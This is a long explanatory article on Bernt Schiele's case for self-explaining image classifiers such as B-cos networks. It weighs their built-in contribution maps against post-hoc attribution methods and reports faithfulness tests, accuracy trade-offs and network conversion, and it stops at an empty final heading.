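# Bernt Schiele's case for vision models that explain themselves

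## What Schiele argues, and the case for explaining finished models

Bernt Schiele is a computer vision researcher who has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken since 2010. He and his co-authors argue that engineers should build image-recognition models that explain themselves, so that a model's own arithmetic shows why it reached each decision. In most work on explaining such models, researchers instead take a model already trained for accuracy and then look for an explanation.

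The models are deep neural networks, which apply many layers of simple numerical operations. A computer sets their adjustable numbers, called weights, by working through a large set of labelled photographs. The network then turns the pixels of a new photograph into a score for each class of object. In the opening example of Schiele's slides from a 2023 summer school, *Interpretability for Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, "goldfinch" gets the highest score. A user can't tell from the score whether the network relied on the bird's plumage or on the branch in the background. This matters in practice, since the same slides include a waterbird that is misclassified because the network relies on the background.

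A *post-hoc attribution* method scores how much each part of the input mattered to a trained network's output, usually as a heat map over the image. An *inherently interpretable* model is designed so that its own computation yields an explanation people can read. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model computed. It is *complete* if the contributions it assigns to the parts of the input add up exactly to the model's output.

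A linear model has all of these virtues. It multiplies each pixel value x_j by a fixed weight w_j and adds up the results, so pixel j contributes exactly w_j·x_j and the contributions sum to the full output. But one fixed set of weights is too crude for recognising birds in photographs. Schiele's programme amounts to keeping this exact breakdown in a network powerful enough to be useful.

### Why change the model

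Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) make the argument most clearly in *B-cos Networks*. They want explanations to be both faithful to the model and readable, and they think existing options force a choice between the two. Many standard networks use ReLUs, units that pass positive signals on and block negative ones. For any single photograph, the pattern of open and blocked units is fixed, so the whole network acts as one linear transformation of the image. That transformation is an accurate account of the computation, but people can't make much sense of it, and it scores poorly in tests of explanation quality. Other methods produce nicer pictures, but Böhle and colleagues write that gains in visual quality "often came at the cost of their model-faithfulness". They therefore propose changing the network, rather than the explanation method, so that the accurate account is also readable.

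Schiele's slides make the point about nice pictures with guided backpropagation, which traces the score back through the network towards the pixels and lets only positive signals through. Schiele applies a sanity check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised in 2018. The check replaces the learned weights of one layer with random numbers and redraws the map, then repeats this with two, five and ten layers. The network, VGG-11, has eleven layers with weights, so randomizing ten of them removes almost everything it learned. If the map still shows a crisp goldfinch after that, the crispness comes from the photograph and the method, and the map is no evidence about what the network learned.

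Schiele also points out that post-hoc methods give surprisingly different maps for the same prediction, and concludes that "not all can be faithful". That doesn't quite follow, because two different maps can both be accurate if they measure different things. A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a pixel, while occlusion measures how far the score drops when a patch is covered.

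Better evidence in the slides comes from a test with a known answer. The experimenters put photographs of different classes into a grid and disconnected a class's output from all but one cell. Any attribution to a disconnected cell must therefore be an error. On this test, according to Schiele's slides, explaining only a network's last layers, as the popular method Grad-CAM does, "can be very misleading".

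### How the claim changed

The argument first appeared with a purpose-built network. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced CoDA networks, whose building block they call a dynamic alignment unit. An ordinary unit applies the same weights to every input. A dynamic alignment unit works out new weights for each input x:

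w(x) = g(ABx + b), with output w(x)ᵀx

Here training sets A, B and b, and g rescales the result so that its length never exceeds one. The output therefore can't exceed the length of x, and it equals that length only if w(x) points in the same direction as x. Training raises the score of the correct class, which turns the weights towards the input patterns that matter for the task.

The matrices A and B together have room for only a few patterns, so the unit can't simply copy its input, which would explain nothing. To show this, Böhle and colleagues trained a unit with room for three patterns to maximise its output on 3,072 noisy images made from three handwritten digits. The patterns it learned were the three clean digits.

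When such layers are stacked, each multiplies its input by a matrix, and these matrices multiply together into a single matrix W(x), so the network's output is W(x)x. These models are called *dynamic linear* because they are linear in form, but the matrix depends on the input. Multiplying a class's row of W(x) by the image, pixel by pixel, gives a *contribution map*, which shows how much each pixel added to or subtracted from that class's score. In one example, a single-layer model misread a handwritten 3 as a 5. The weights for "3" are negative along an overlong stroke at the top of the digit, which is a sensible explanation of the mistake.

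The accuracy claim in 2021 was modest in scope. CoDA networks matched VGG and ResNet models, two standard families, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImagenet, which are collections of small images. For the much larger ImageNet collection, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Optimising for Interpretability*, combined CoDA networks with conventional ones. They could then claim good explanations only in terms of intermediate layers, a weaker result than tracing the output back to the pixels.

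B-cos networks removed much of this awkwardness in 2022. The B-cos transform replaces the usual weighted sum in standard architectures and shrinks a unit's output when its weights and input point in different directions. Moritz Böhle, then Schiele's doctoral student, and his colleagues could now test directly on ImageNet. They concluded that "strong performance and interpretability need not be at odds", though they acknowledged "minor drops in classification accuracy". Böhle made a stronger claim in CVPR Daily, the newspaper of the main computer vision conference, saying that with the right design "we can maintain accuracy".

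The 2022 paper left open whether the idea would carry over to transformers, which were then taking over the field. A year later Schiele's slides reported that it did, with results similar to those of standard vision transformers "in comparable setting". The slides end by using explanations to guide training. In one experiment the training photographs show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so a network can classify the birds by background alone. Schiele's co-authors added a training term that rewards attribution inside a box drawn around the bird, and accuracy improved on birds shown against the opposite background. This works with several attribution methods, so it is a reason to want good explanations of any kind and does little to favour built-in ones.

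Schiele's public statement of the case has hardly changed since then. The abstract of Schiele's Grenoble lecture of November 2024, *Inherent Interpretability for Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describes "performant image classifiers with a high degree of inherent interpretability" that outperform existing attribution methods both in measurements and on visual inspection. The abstract of Schiele's Rome talk of September 2025 has the same title and almost the same wording. Schiele does not claim in either abstract that these classifiers are as accurate as conventional models, and both abstracts cover only image classification.

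### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Others argued before Schiele's group that people should stop explaining opaque models, most famously the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin writes about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, and calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts about as well.

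Rudin's central claim is that "Explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the resulting policy, that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy.

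The claim works well against explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first, but less well against explanations in general. A summary can leave things out without being false, and a method that calculates its scores from the network's own weights isn't imitating the network.

For images, Rudin objects instead that a heat map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin's example is a photograph of a husky for which the "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" maps look essentially the same. Schiele's models only partly meet this objection. Training pushes each class's weights towards patterns that distinguish that class, but Rudin usually has in mind a model constrained in form, ideally sparse enough for a person to see how all the variables work together. A B-cos network is still a deep network with a different matrix for every photograph,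 and the user still has to read a map. Rudin allows for a spectrum of interpretability, and B-cos networks are well short of the transparent end.

### The case for explaining finished models

The leading defenders of post-hoc explanation work in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) set out the approach in a long review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*. Post-hoc methods, they write, "take any model, typically the best performing one", and analyse it in a second step. Their co-author Klaus-Robert Müller also lists Schiele's institute among his affiliations.

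Explaining a finished model requires no retraining, so the model's accuracy stays the same. Users of a new and better architecture don't have to wait for an interpretable version. An auditor checking a network that a hospital already uses needs an explanation of that network, so a different network that explains itself doesn't help. The review gives the example of medical images with artefacts unrelated to the disease, where an explanation can expose a model that relies on them before it does harm.

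Post-hoc explanations can also be complete. Integrated gradients, a standard method, moves in small steps from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real photograph. At each step it measures how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, and it multiplies the accumulated sensitivity by the change in that pixel. The resulting scores add up to the model's output, provided the output for the baseline is zero. This weakens any case for inherent interpretability that rests on exact sums. Completeness also guarantees little, because there are endless ways to divide a number among fifty thousand pixels.

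Samek and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. When they fed a network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient changed far more quickly than the prediction did. Explanations that use the raw gradient are therefore noisy, and much of the work since has gone into methods that avoid this noise.

A newer paper from the same institutions, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), lists recent work that uses attribution to correct models that rely on spurious cues, to steer language models and to find the components responsible for a behaviour. All of these uses presuppose an existing model. The paper also responds to the randomisation check by treating the backward calculation as a game whose moves trace paths from the output to the pixels, and comparing the distributions of those paths. Trained and randomised networks differ on this measure even where their heat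 maps look alike. This defends the calculation behind the map, but Schiele's complaint was about the maps themselves, and the measure doesn't help somebody who has only the map to look at.

### Post-hoc work from Schiele's own group

In practice the two approaches mix. CVPR's 2026 tutorial *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models* covers both, and Schiele has co-authored papers on post-hoc explanation, two of which bear directly on the argument.

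Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, started from pre-trained networks, froze them, and then trained only a final classification layer on top. They did this with two different training objectives. The usual one, cross-entropy, depends only on how the class scores compare with each other. Add the same amount δ to every score and the predicted probabilities don't change:

exp(y_c + δ) / Σ_k exp(y_k + δ) = exp(y_c) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

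Adding the same vector to every class's weights produces such a shift. The predictions stay the same for every image, but the weights change, and attribution methods use the weights. Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent layers and explained the same class with each. They measured the *localisation score*, the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct image in a grid of images of different classes. One layer scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

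Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom by judging each class separately. For a conventional network pre-trained with the DINO method, switching to it raised the localisation score of explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method, from 52% to 92%. For a B-cos network with the same pre-training, the score of the built-in explanations rose from 43% to 80%. So even models labelled "inherently interpretable" need testing. An explanation can account exactly for the goldfinch score and still explain poorly why goldfinch beat the other classes, if the score is meaningful only in comparison with theirs. The B-cos networks of 2022 avoided this problem because their designers trained them with binary cross-entropy from the start.

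The other paper, *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), is harder to reconcile with Schiele's position. It presents a post-hoc method for standard vision transformers that borrows the dynamic linear idea, treating each layer as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. The layer's gradient is then the matrix itself plus a term for how the matrix changes with the input. DAVE drops the second term, which is unstable, and averages what remains over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the photograph, which removes grid-like artefacts.

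Wróbel and colleagues also tested DAVE on B-cos transformers, where it beat the models' built-in explanations. Their grid test checks whether the highest-scoring location falls in the right region, and their box test measures the share of attribution inside a box around the object.

| Model | Explanation | Grid test (%) | Box test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, a conventional transformer | DAVE | 65.8 | 82.4 |
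| B-cos transformer | built-in | 79.7 | 69.4 |
| B-cos transformer | DAVE | 84.0 | 78.6 |
| B-cos transformer with convolutional first layers | built-in | 87.7 | 75.6 |
| B-cos transformer with convolutional first layers | DAVE | 88.4 | 79.6 |

Four months after the Rome abstract, DAVE, a method Schiele co-authored, outperformed the built-in maps on the B-cos models themselves. On the grid test, changing the model still matters more than changing the method: the B-cos transformers score well above the conventional one with any of the explanation methods. On the box test, the conventional transformer with DAVE beats every B-cos entry. But both tests give a map a higher score for highlighting the object, and if a network relies on the background, its map should highlight the background. An average over 50 altered photographs may therefore locate the object better than the exact sum for the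 one photograph the network classified, yet be a less accurate record of that classification.

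## Are the built-in explanations faithful to the model?

Schiele's group says a B-cos network's contribution map is an exact account of how the network produced its score. In one sense this is true, because it follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't settle some things people usually want to learn from an explanation.

### How a B-cos network produces its map

The weighted sum in an ordinary unit, w·x, depends on the length of the weight vector w, the length of the input x and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In 2022 Böhle and colleagues made two changes. They fixed the length of the weight vector at one (written ŵ), and they multiplied the sum by an extra power of the cosine:

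output = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The designer chooses B. At B = 1, the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. At B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights, where the cosine is 0.5, produces a quarter of the largest output possible for an input of that length, while a linear unit would produce half.

For any one photograph the extra factor is just a number. The unit therefore still multiplies its input by a set of weights, namely ŵ shrunk by that number. A whole layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are these shrunken weight vectors and, as in CoDA networks, the layers' matrices multiply together into one (a₂, …, a_L are the inputs to the later layers):

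output = W_L(a_L) ⋯ W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x)x

A class's contribution map is the elementwise product of its row of W(x) and the image. The class's score is the dot product of that row and the image, so the map's entries must sum to the score.

This works only if the network has no biases, the constants that ordinary units add to their sums. With biases the output becomes W(x)x + b(x), and b(x) cannot be attributed to any pixel. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with the biases left in and measured how much the bias term contributed to the gap between the two highest class scores. In networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals, it supplied most of the gap, so a map of the pixels' contributions would have missed most of the reason the top class won. They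 therefore set the biases to zero and removed the additive constants from the normalisation layers too.

Training makes the map readable. As in CoDA networks, each unit's output is limited, so training turns the weights towards the patterns that distinguish the correct class. This alignment pressure acts on every layer, because the network reaches its maximum output only if every unit does. A larger B makes the pressure stronger. When Böhle and colleagues raised B from 1 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10, the rows of W(x) came to look more like the horse or car in the photograph, and localisation scores rose.

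A black pixel has the value zero, and zero times any weight is zero, so it could never contribute anything or show up in the map. The networks therefore receive each colour value r together with its complement 1 − r, which lets dark regions contribute.

### What an exact sum leaves out

The main difficulty is that an input can affect the output even when its contribution is zero. Suppose a single unit has inputs x = (3, 4), weights w = (1, 0) and B = 2. The length of x is 5, so the cosine between x and w is 3/5, and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. If the second input is changed to 0, x points in the same direction as w, the cosine becomes 1, and the output rises by 1.2 to 3.

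The second input added nothing to the sum ŵ·x, but it helped set the scaling factor of 0.6, which the contribution map treats as fixed.

Integrated gradients divides the same 1.8 differently:

| | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in contributions | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Fall in output when the input is set to 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

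The built-in explanation correctly predicts the effect of removing the first input but not the second. Integrated gradients is nearly right about the second and far off on the first. No complete method could do better on both, because the effects of removal add up to 0.6 and the output is 1.8. For a unit like this, the designer of an explanation has to choose between contributions that sum exactly to the output and correct predictions about removal.

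More than one W(x) can also reproduce the model's output exactly. Suppose a model computes the product x₁·x₂. The row (x₂, 0) times the input equals this product and gives the first factor all the credit. The row (0, x₁) times the input also equals it, but gives the second factor all the credit.

Something similar happens in the attention layers of transformers. Each layer compares image patches to compute attention weights A(X), then uses them to mix the patches' values, VX. Böhle and colleagues write the result as A(X)V times X and include A(X)V in the matrix. This treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the image. A patch may strongly affect how much weight other patches receive, but this effect isn't counted as part of its own contribution.

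A defender can reply that W(x) is not an arbitrary choice, because it is the product of the matrices that the network applies, layer by layer. *FaCT* (2025), a later paper from the group, says its explanations "faithfully reproduce the output logits", the raw class scores. But reproducing the scores only establishes completeness, which is easy to achieve. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) give a more convincing argument in *B-cos GNNs*. They grant that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but argue that training aligns B-cos weights with the patterns the network has learned to respond to, which makes the contributions meaningful.

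That is a good reason to read a B-cos matrix rather than a ReLU one. It doesn't help with the two-input example, where the weights already point at exactly what the unit responds to. The ReLU matrix has the advantage of also being the gradient, so it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to any pixel. In the B-cos example, slightly raising the second input lowers the output, although that input's entry in W(x) is zero.

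The built-in map faithfully records the multiplication of the image by W(x), but it omits how the image determined W(x). Experiments are needed to show how much this omission matters in a trained network.

### The grid pointing game

The group's main evidence is the localisation score from the grid pointing game, a test it devised for its earlier CoDA networks. Böhle and colleagues built 500 3×3 grids from the photographs that the network classified correctly and most confidently. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score 11%.

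For vision transformers they used 2×2 grids, where an explanation spread evenly across the image scores 25%. An artificial grid disturbs a transformer more than a convolutional network, because attention spans the whole image while convolutions process small neighbourhoods, so they ran the transformer on overlapping windows of the grid.

| Architecture | Built-in map of the B-cos version (%) | Integrated gradients on the B-cos version (%) | Integrated gradients on the ordinary version (%) |
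|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.4 | 46.3 | 24.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-B, a transformer | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

The B-cos ResNet-50's built-in maps score 63.3 points higher than integrated gradients on the ordinary ResNet-50. About half of that gap comes from the change of model, since integrated gradients scores 57.5% on the B-cos network. The other 32.7 points come from the built-in maps outperforming integrated gradients on the same network. Integrated gradients is also a fairly weak baseline on this test, and Grad-CAM does much better, though its maps are coarse.

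As with the tests of DAVE, a faithful map can lose points here, for instance by showing that the network drew some of its evidence for "goldfinch" from a branch in the neighbouring photograph. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that scores improve when they keep only the strongest 11,300 or so pixels of each map, even though this discards real contributions and makes the map less complete.

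### When the map is right and the model is odd

Some of the most persuasive evidence that the built-in maps are faithful comes from cases where they looked bad. In some B-cos networks, including a ResNet-18, the maps highlighted the borders of the photograph regardless of what it showed. Böhle and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a substitute for the missing bias terms. Because every image has borders, the networks used them to add a large positive amount to every class's score, then used features of the object to subtract from the scores of the wrong classes.

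When the researchers subtracted the average over all classes, the edges vanished and the object appeared. They chose to fix the training instead, changing the target for each wrong class from zero to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. This removed the incentive to drive those scores far below zero, and the maps then concentrated on the object. The original maps had accurately shown unintended behavior, but they were useless for understanding why the network had predicted "goldfinch", so alignment pressure alone doesn't guarantee a readable map.

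*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. Schiele is a co-author, so this is not an independent test. The B-cos maps of pneumonia X-rays had a grid pattern. It came from layers that shrink the image by keeping only every second position, which turns fine detail into false regular patterns. The pattern enters W(x) and therefore the map. The researchers fixed this by filtering out the fine detail before shrinking.

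With a ResNet-50, the overlap between the strongest part of the map and the radiologists' boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive attribution inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to between 20% and 21%. With the larger ConvNeXt-Base, both measures improved slightly, though the overlap reached only about 2%. These figures are modest for maps that Arya and colleagues call suitable for clinical use. They could mean that the maps are poor, or that the network diagnoses pneumonia from something outside the boxes.

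B-cos transformers have a different gap. They add a learned position signal to each patch to tell the network where the patch came from. Part of the score then comes from these signals, so the exact-sum guarantee fails for the pixel contributions, which are all a user sees. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are incomplete. They report that position signals did not harm interpretability in their experiments, and they leave removing them to future work.

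### Independent tests

Groß and colleagues at Saarland University, who are outside Schiele's group, tested the idea in 2026 on graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. In one of their datasets, a molecule's class depends on which halogen (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) is attached to a carbon ring and on the relative positions of the two halogen atoms. There are nine classes, and the correct explanation is a known set of eight atoms. A network must use both the type of atom and the arrangement to separate all nine classes.

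Across benchmarks with known answers, the B-cos explanations matched the true reasons better than those from two post-hoc methods and a rival self-explaining design. This is better evidence than a grid of photographs, because the benchmarks' designers closed off the obvious shortcuts. The evidence still depends on the assumption that the network learned the intended reason.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) of the Technical University of Darmstadt avoided that assumption by removing parts of an image and measuring how the output changed. They rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They could redraw any bird without its beak, for example, and record how far the network's score fell. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data, so that the score wouldn't fall merely because such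 birds were unfamiliar. They thank Schiele and Böhle for feedback, but neither is an author.

The correctness score compares the explanation's ranking of parts with their ranking by actual effect. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means no relation. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.69, against 0.59 for integrated gradients and 0.55 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet-50. That is a real advantage, but the choice of ordinary architecture mattered as much, since Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on a VGG network.

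The B-cos maps did worse than integrated gradients, 0.89 against 0.98, on whether explanations for two classes highlight each class's own parts. B-cos led by 0.82 to 0.81 on the average of the study's three measures, but retraining a model could shift that average by as much as 0.04, so the lead means little. Hesse and colleagues called correctness a weakness of every method they examined. They also warned that photograph grids can be too unlike the training images to give a reliable test.

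A year later the same researchers, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, moved to real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each ImageNet test photograph into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and recorded how far the correct class's score fell. They then computed the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution in each patch, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Before the test, they fine-tuned every network on photographs, half of which had a patch missing.

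The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 0.314. The best post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50, a variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.255, and Grad-CAM scored 0.236. The built-in map again scored highest, but it still only weakly predicted the effect of removing a patch.

BagNet, another self-explaining network, clearly scored highest, at 0.797. It scores small windows of the photograph separately, each 33 pixels across, and combines the results. Blanking out a patch therefore changes the explanation only for the windows that touch it. In a B-cos network, a change in one place can alter the matrix applied everywhere else. Both networks can express their output as an exact sum over the input, so exactness can't account for the difference between 0.314 and 0.797. The most likely explanation is the one in the two-input example. BagNet's simplicity makes it clearly less accurate, and it can't combine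 evidence from distant parts of a photograph before scoring it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to B-cos. Fine-tuning raised the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst-case missing patches by 12 points but raised the B-cos network's by only 4, so the B-cos network may still have been reacting partly to how unusual a blank square is. The test also ignores fine detail within each patch, which is one of the main attractions of B-cos maps.

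Removal tests also have a more basic limit. If a photograph shows two wheels and either one is enough for the network to recognise a car, blanking out one wheel barely changes the network's output, even though both are evidence. Hesse and colleagues accept that their test treats each patch as acting alone. They think the only exact explanation is the model itself, and that any explanation simple enough for a person to understand is an approximation.

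Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to produce maps that do well on removal tests. They had to guard against maps that exploit pixel-level quirks, and they note that the results depend on what replaces the deleted region. Scores on these tests, whether high or middling, therefore can't settle whether a map is faithful. To find out whether the goldfinch score would stay high without the branch, it is safer to cover the branch and run the network again than to rely on a B-cos map.

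## What built-in explanations cost in accuracy and training

Covering the branch and running the network again works on any network, so a built-in map is worth having only if it doesn't reduce accuracy or add to training much. Schiele's group says it doesn't. The usual measure is accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test photographs for which a network scores the correct class highest out of 1,000.

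### Accuracy from 2022 to 2024

The group's first ImageNet results, in 2022, covered four convolutional networks. The B-cos version of VGG-11 beat the ordinary one by 0.6 percentage points, while the other three scored 1.1 to 1.9 points lower than their ordinary versions. The researchers closed the gap for DenseNet-121 by training the B-cos version for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, but they gave the ordinary network no extra training. B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size, because of the extra arithmetic in every unit. The group expected better code to reduce the extra time.

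The journal version, which Böhle and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2024, covers many more networks. With the standard 90 passes through the training data, the B-cos versions of all eleven convolutional networks were less accurate than the ordinary versions, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The B-cos VGG-11 lost its earlier advantage, scoring 1.4 points below a stronger ordinary version that reached 70.4%. Some other networks lost more.

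| Network | Training | B-cos accuracy (%) | Change from ordinary version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 passes | 75.9 | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90 passes | 75.6 | −2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 passes | 79.5 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 passes | 80.2 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 passes | 77.5 | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 passes | 79.7 | −4.4 |
| ViT-Tiny, the smallest transformer | 90 passes | 60.0 | −10.3 |
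| ViT-Small | 90 passes | 69.2 | −5.2 |
| ViT-B | 90 passes | 74.4 | −0.9 |
| ViT-L | 90 passes | 75.1 | −0.7 |

For transformers, the accuracy gap between B-cos and ordinary versions shrinks as the network grows, and a B-cos ViT-B with convolutional first layers even beat its ordinary version by 0.3 points. This is encouraging, since people mostly want explanations for large models.

The ResNet-50 results are less encouraging, because the longer training recipe improved the ordinary network by 4.8 points and the B-cos network by only 3.6. Böhle and colleagues note that ConvNeXt's designers had carefully tuned that recipe for the ordinary version, and they expect B-cos networks to improve a lot with similar effort. They may be right, but engineers tune almost every recipe for ordinary networks, so anyone who switches to B-cos will gain less from them until somebody does the tuning.

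### Which ordinary network to compare with

B-cos networks have no biases, so Böhle and colleagues also trained the eleven ordinary convolutional networks without them. The B-cos versions were more accurate than these bias-free networks in nine cases and at most 0.6 points less accurate in the other two.

Most of that improvement comes from the ordinary networks getting worse. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 70.1% without its biases, below that of the bias-free ResNet-34, which is a third as deep. Extra depth shouldn't hurt that much, so the training recipe was probably a poor fit for the bias-free ResNet-101.

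For a user deciding whether to switch, the relevant comparison is with normal networks, since nobody has to give up biases. The comparison with bias-free networks helps show where accuracy is lost. A ReLU network without biases also gives exact sums, but they are unreadable, so someone who insists on exact sums seems to lose almost no further accuracy by choosing the readable B-cos version.

On the small CIFAR-10 images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 made the explanation maps easier to read but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

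### Converting a trained network

Training from scratch is a serious drawback for anyone who already has a good network. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this training by converting the existing network. They start by observing that an ordinary unit is already a B-cos unit with B = 1 and a bias, if its weights keep their original length.

The first step is to make the network accept each colour value together with its complement. Image networks usually subtract the average from each colour value, and after that the complement is just the negative of the colour value r′. Arya and colleagues split each first-layer weight w in two, which leaves the sum unchanged:

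(w/2)·r′ + (−w/2)·(−r′) = w·r′

Arya and colleagues keep the ReLUs, which are compatible with the exact sum. At this point the network computes exactly what it did before, and its maps are still hard to read. They then set B to 2 and every bias to zero. This changes what the network computes, so they fine-tune it, training it further from its existing weights for 90 passes through the training data. They also tried raising B and shrinking the biases gradually, but the abrupt change worked about as well.

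In a test on ResNet-18, removing the biases raised the localisation score from 47.2% to 87.6% and barely changed accuracy, which went from 71.2% to 71.5%. Biases made almost no difference in a converted ResNet-50, which scored 92.6% with them and 92.7% without. Raising B had a more consistent effect. A bias-free ResNet-50 scored 45.8% at B = 1 and 86.4% at B = 1.25, with no loss of accuracy.

Arya and colleagues converted twelve networks, and five of them became more accurate than the originals. But conversion includes 90 extra passes through the training data, so they also trained the originals for 90 more passes with the same recipe. After that, ten of the twelve originals were more accurate than their converted versions.

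| Network | Ordinary (%) | Ordinary, trained further (%) | B-cos from scratch, 90 passes (%) | Converted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, better-trained weights | 80.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 70.3 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-L | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

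For the convolutional networks and the larger transformers, the converted and further-trained versions are within half a point of each other, but the two smallest transformers lose 2.5 and 2.8 points.

Converting the better-trained ResNet-50 to a B-cos network lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 77.3%. Most of that drop comes from the fine-tuning recipe, since the ordinary network lost almost as much accuracy under the same fine-tuning. Anyone who converts the 80.9% network this way still ends up with a less accurate one. The most accurate B-cos ResNet-50 remains the one that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch for 600 passes through the training data, which reached 79.5%.

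Conversion saves training time. According to Arya and colleagues, converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch 5.2 times faster on average. That average covers only ten networks, because the two largest transformers with convolutional first layers never reached that accuracy. It also excludes the training of the original network, which is reasonable if that network already exists. The saving is only in training, since a converted network still computes the extra cosine factor every time it runs.

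The converted networks' maps were about as good as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. In their slides for *B-cosification*, Arya, Böhle and colleagues report that the converted networks' maps scored 33 to 71 points higher on localisation than the same kind of map on the ordinary networks. This is a weak baseline, but their maps also beat Grad-CAM and other post-hoc methods on the two architectures where the researchers compared them.

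Accuracy can also be a poor measure of how much performance a network loses by having built-in explanations. In the chest X-ray study by Arya and colleagues, the B-cos ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.5%, against 83.5% for the ordinary one, but it detected 74.8% of pneumonia cases against 50.6%. A network can detect more cases just by raising more false alarms. With ConvNeXt-Base, however, the artefact-free B-cos versions also had a better chance of scoring a random pneumonia X-ray above a random healthy one, 88% against 82%. That measure doesn't depend on the threshold for labelling an X-ray as pneumonia, so the B-cos versions were better there at telling the two apart.

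### Converting CLIP

The most ambitious conversion was of CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. This allows zero-shot classification, in which a user classifies a photograph by checking whether its numbers are closer to those for "a photo of a cow" or "a photo of a sheep", without training the model on labelled photos of cows and sheep.

Arya and colleagues converted the image half of a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 and trained it to reproduce the original's outputs. They trained one version on ImageNet and another on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. An ImageNet run took a day or two on a few graphics processors, while 90 passes over CC3M took 28 days.

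The original's zero-shot accuracy on everyday images averaged 51.5%, against 47.2% for the ImageNet version and 44.7% for the CC3M version. The ImageNet version lost only one point on ImageNet, the kind of image used for its conversion, but it lost far more on some other kinds of image, falling from 54% to 37% on car models and from 30% to 11% on house numbers. With a simple classifier trained on top, the ImageNet version reached 76.7% on everyday images, against 77.8% for the original. The conversion seems to have preserved most of the visual information and done more damage to the match between images and text.

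The researchers tested the maps on photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. The converted model's maps put more of their positive attribution inside the boxes than Grad-CAM's maps of the original CLIP did. The maps became much sharper when the researchers explained only the parts of the image most similar to the text. But CLIP weights the parts of the image differently when it classifies, so the sharpest maps explain a score that the model doesn't use to classify.

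### Does the cost stay small at scale?

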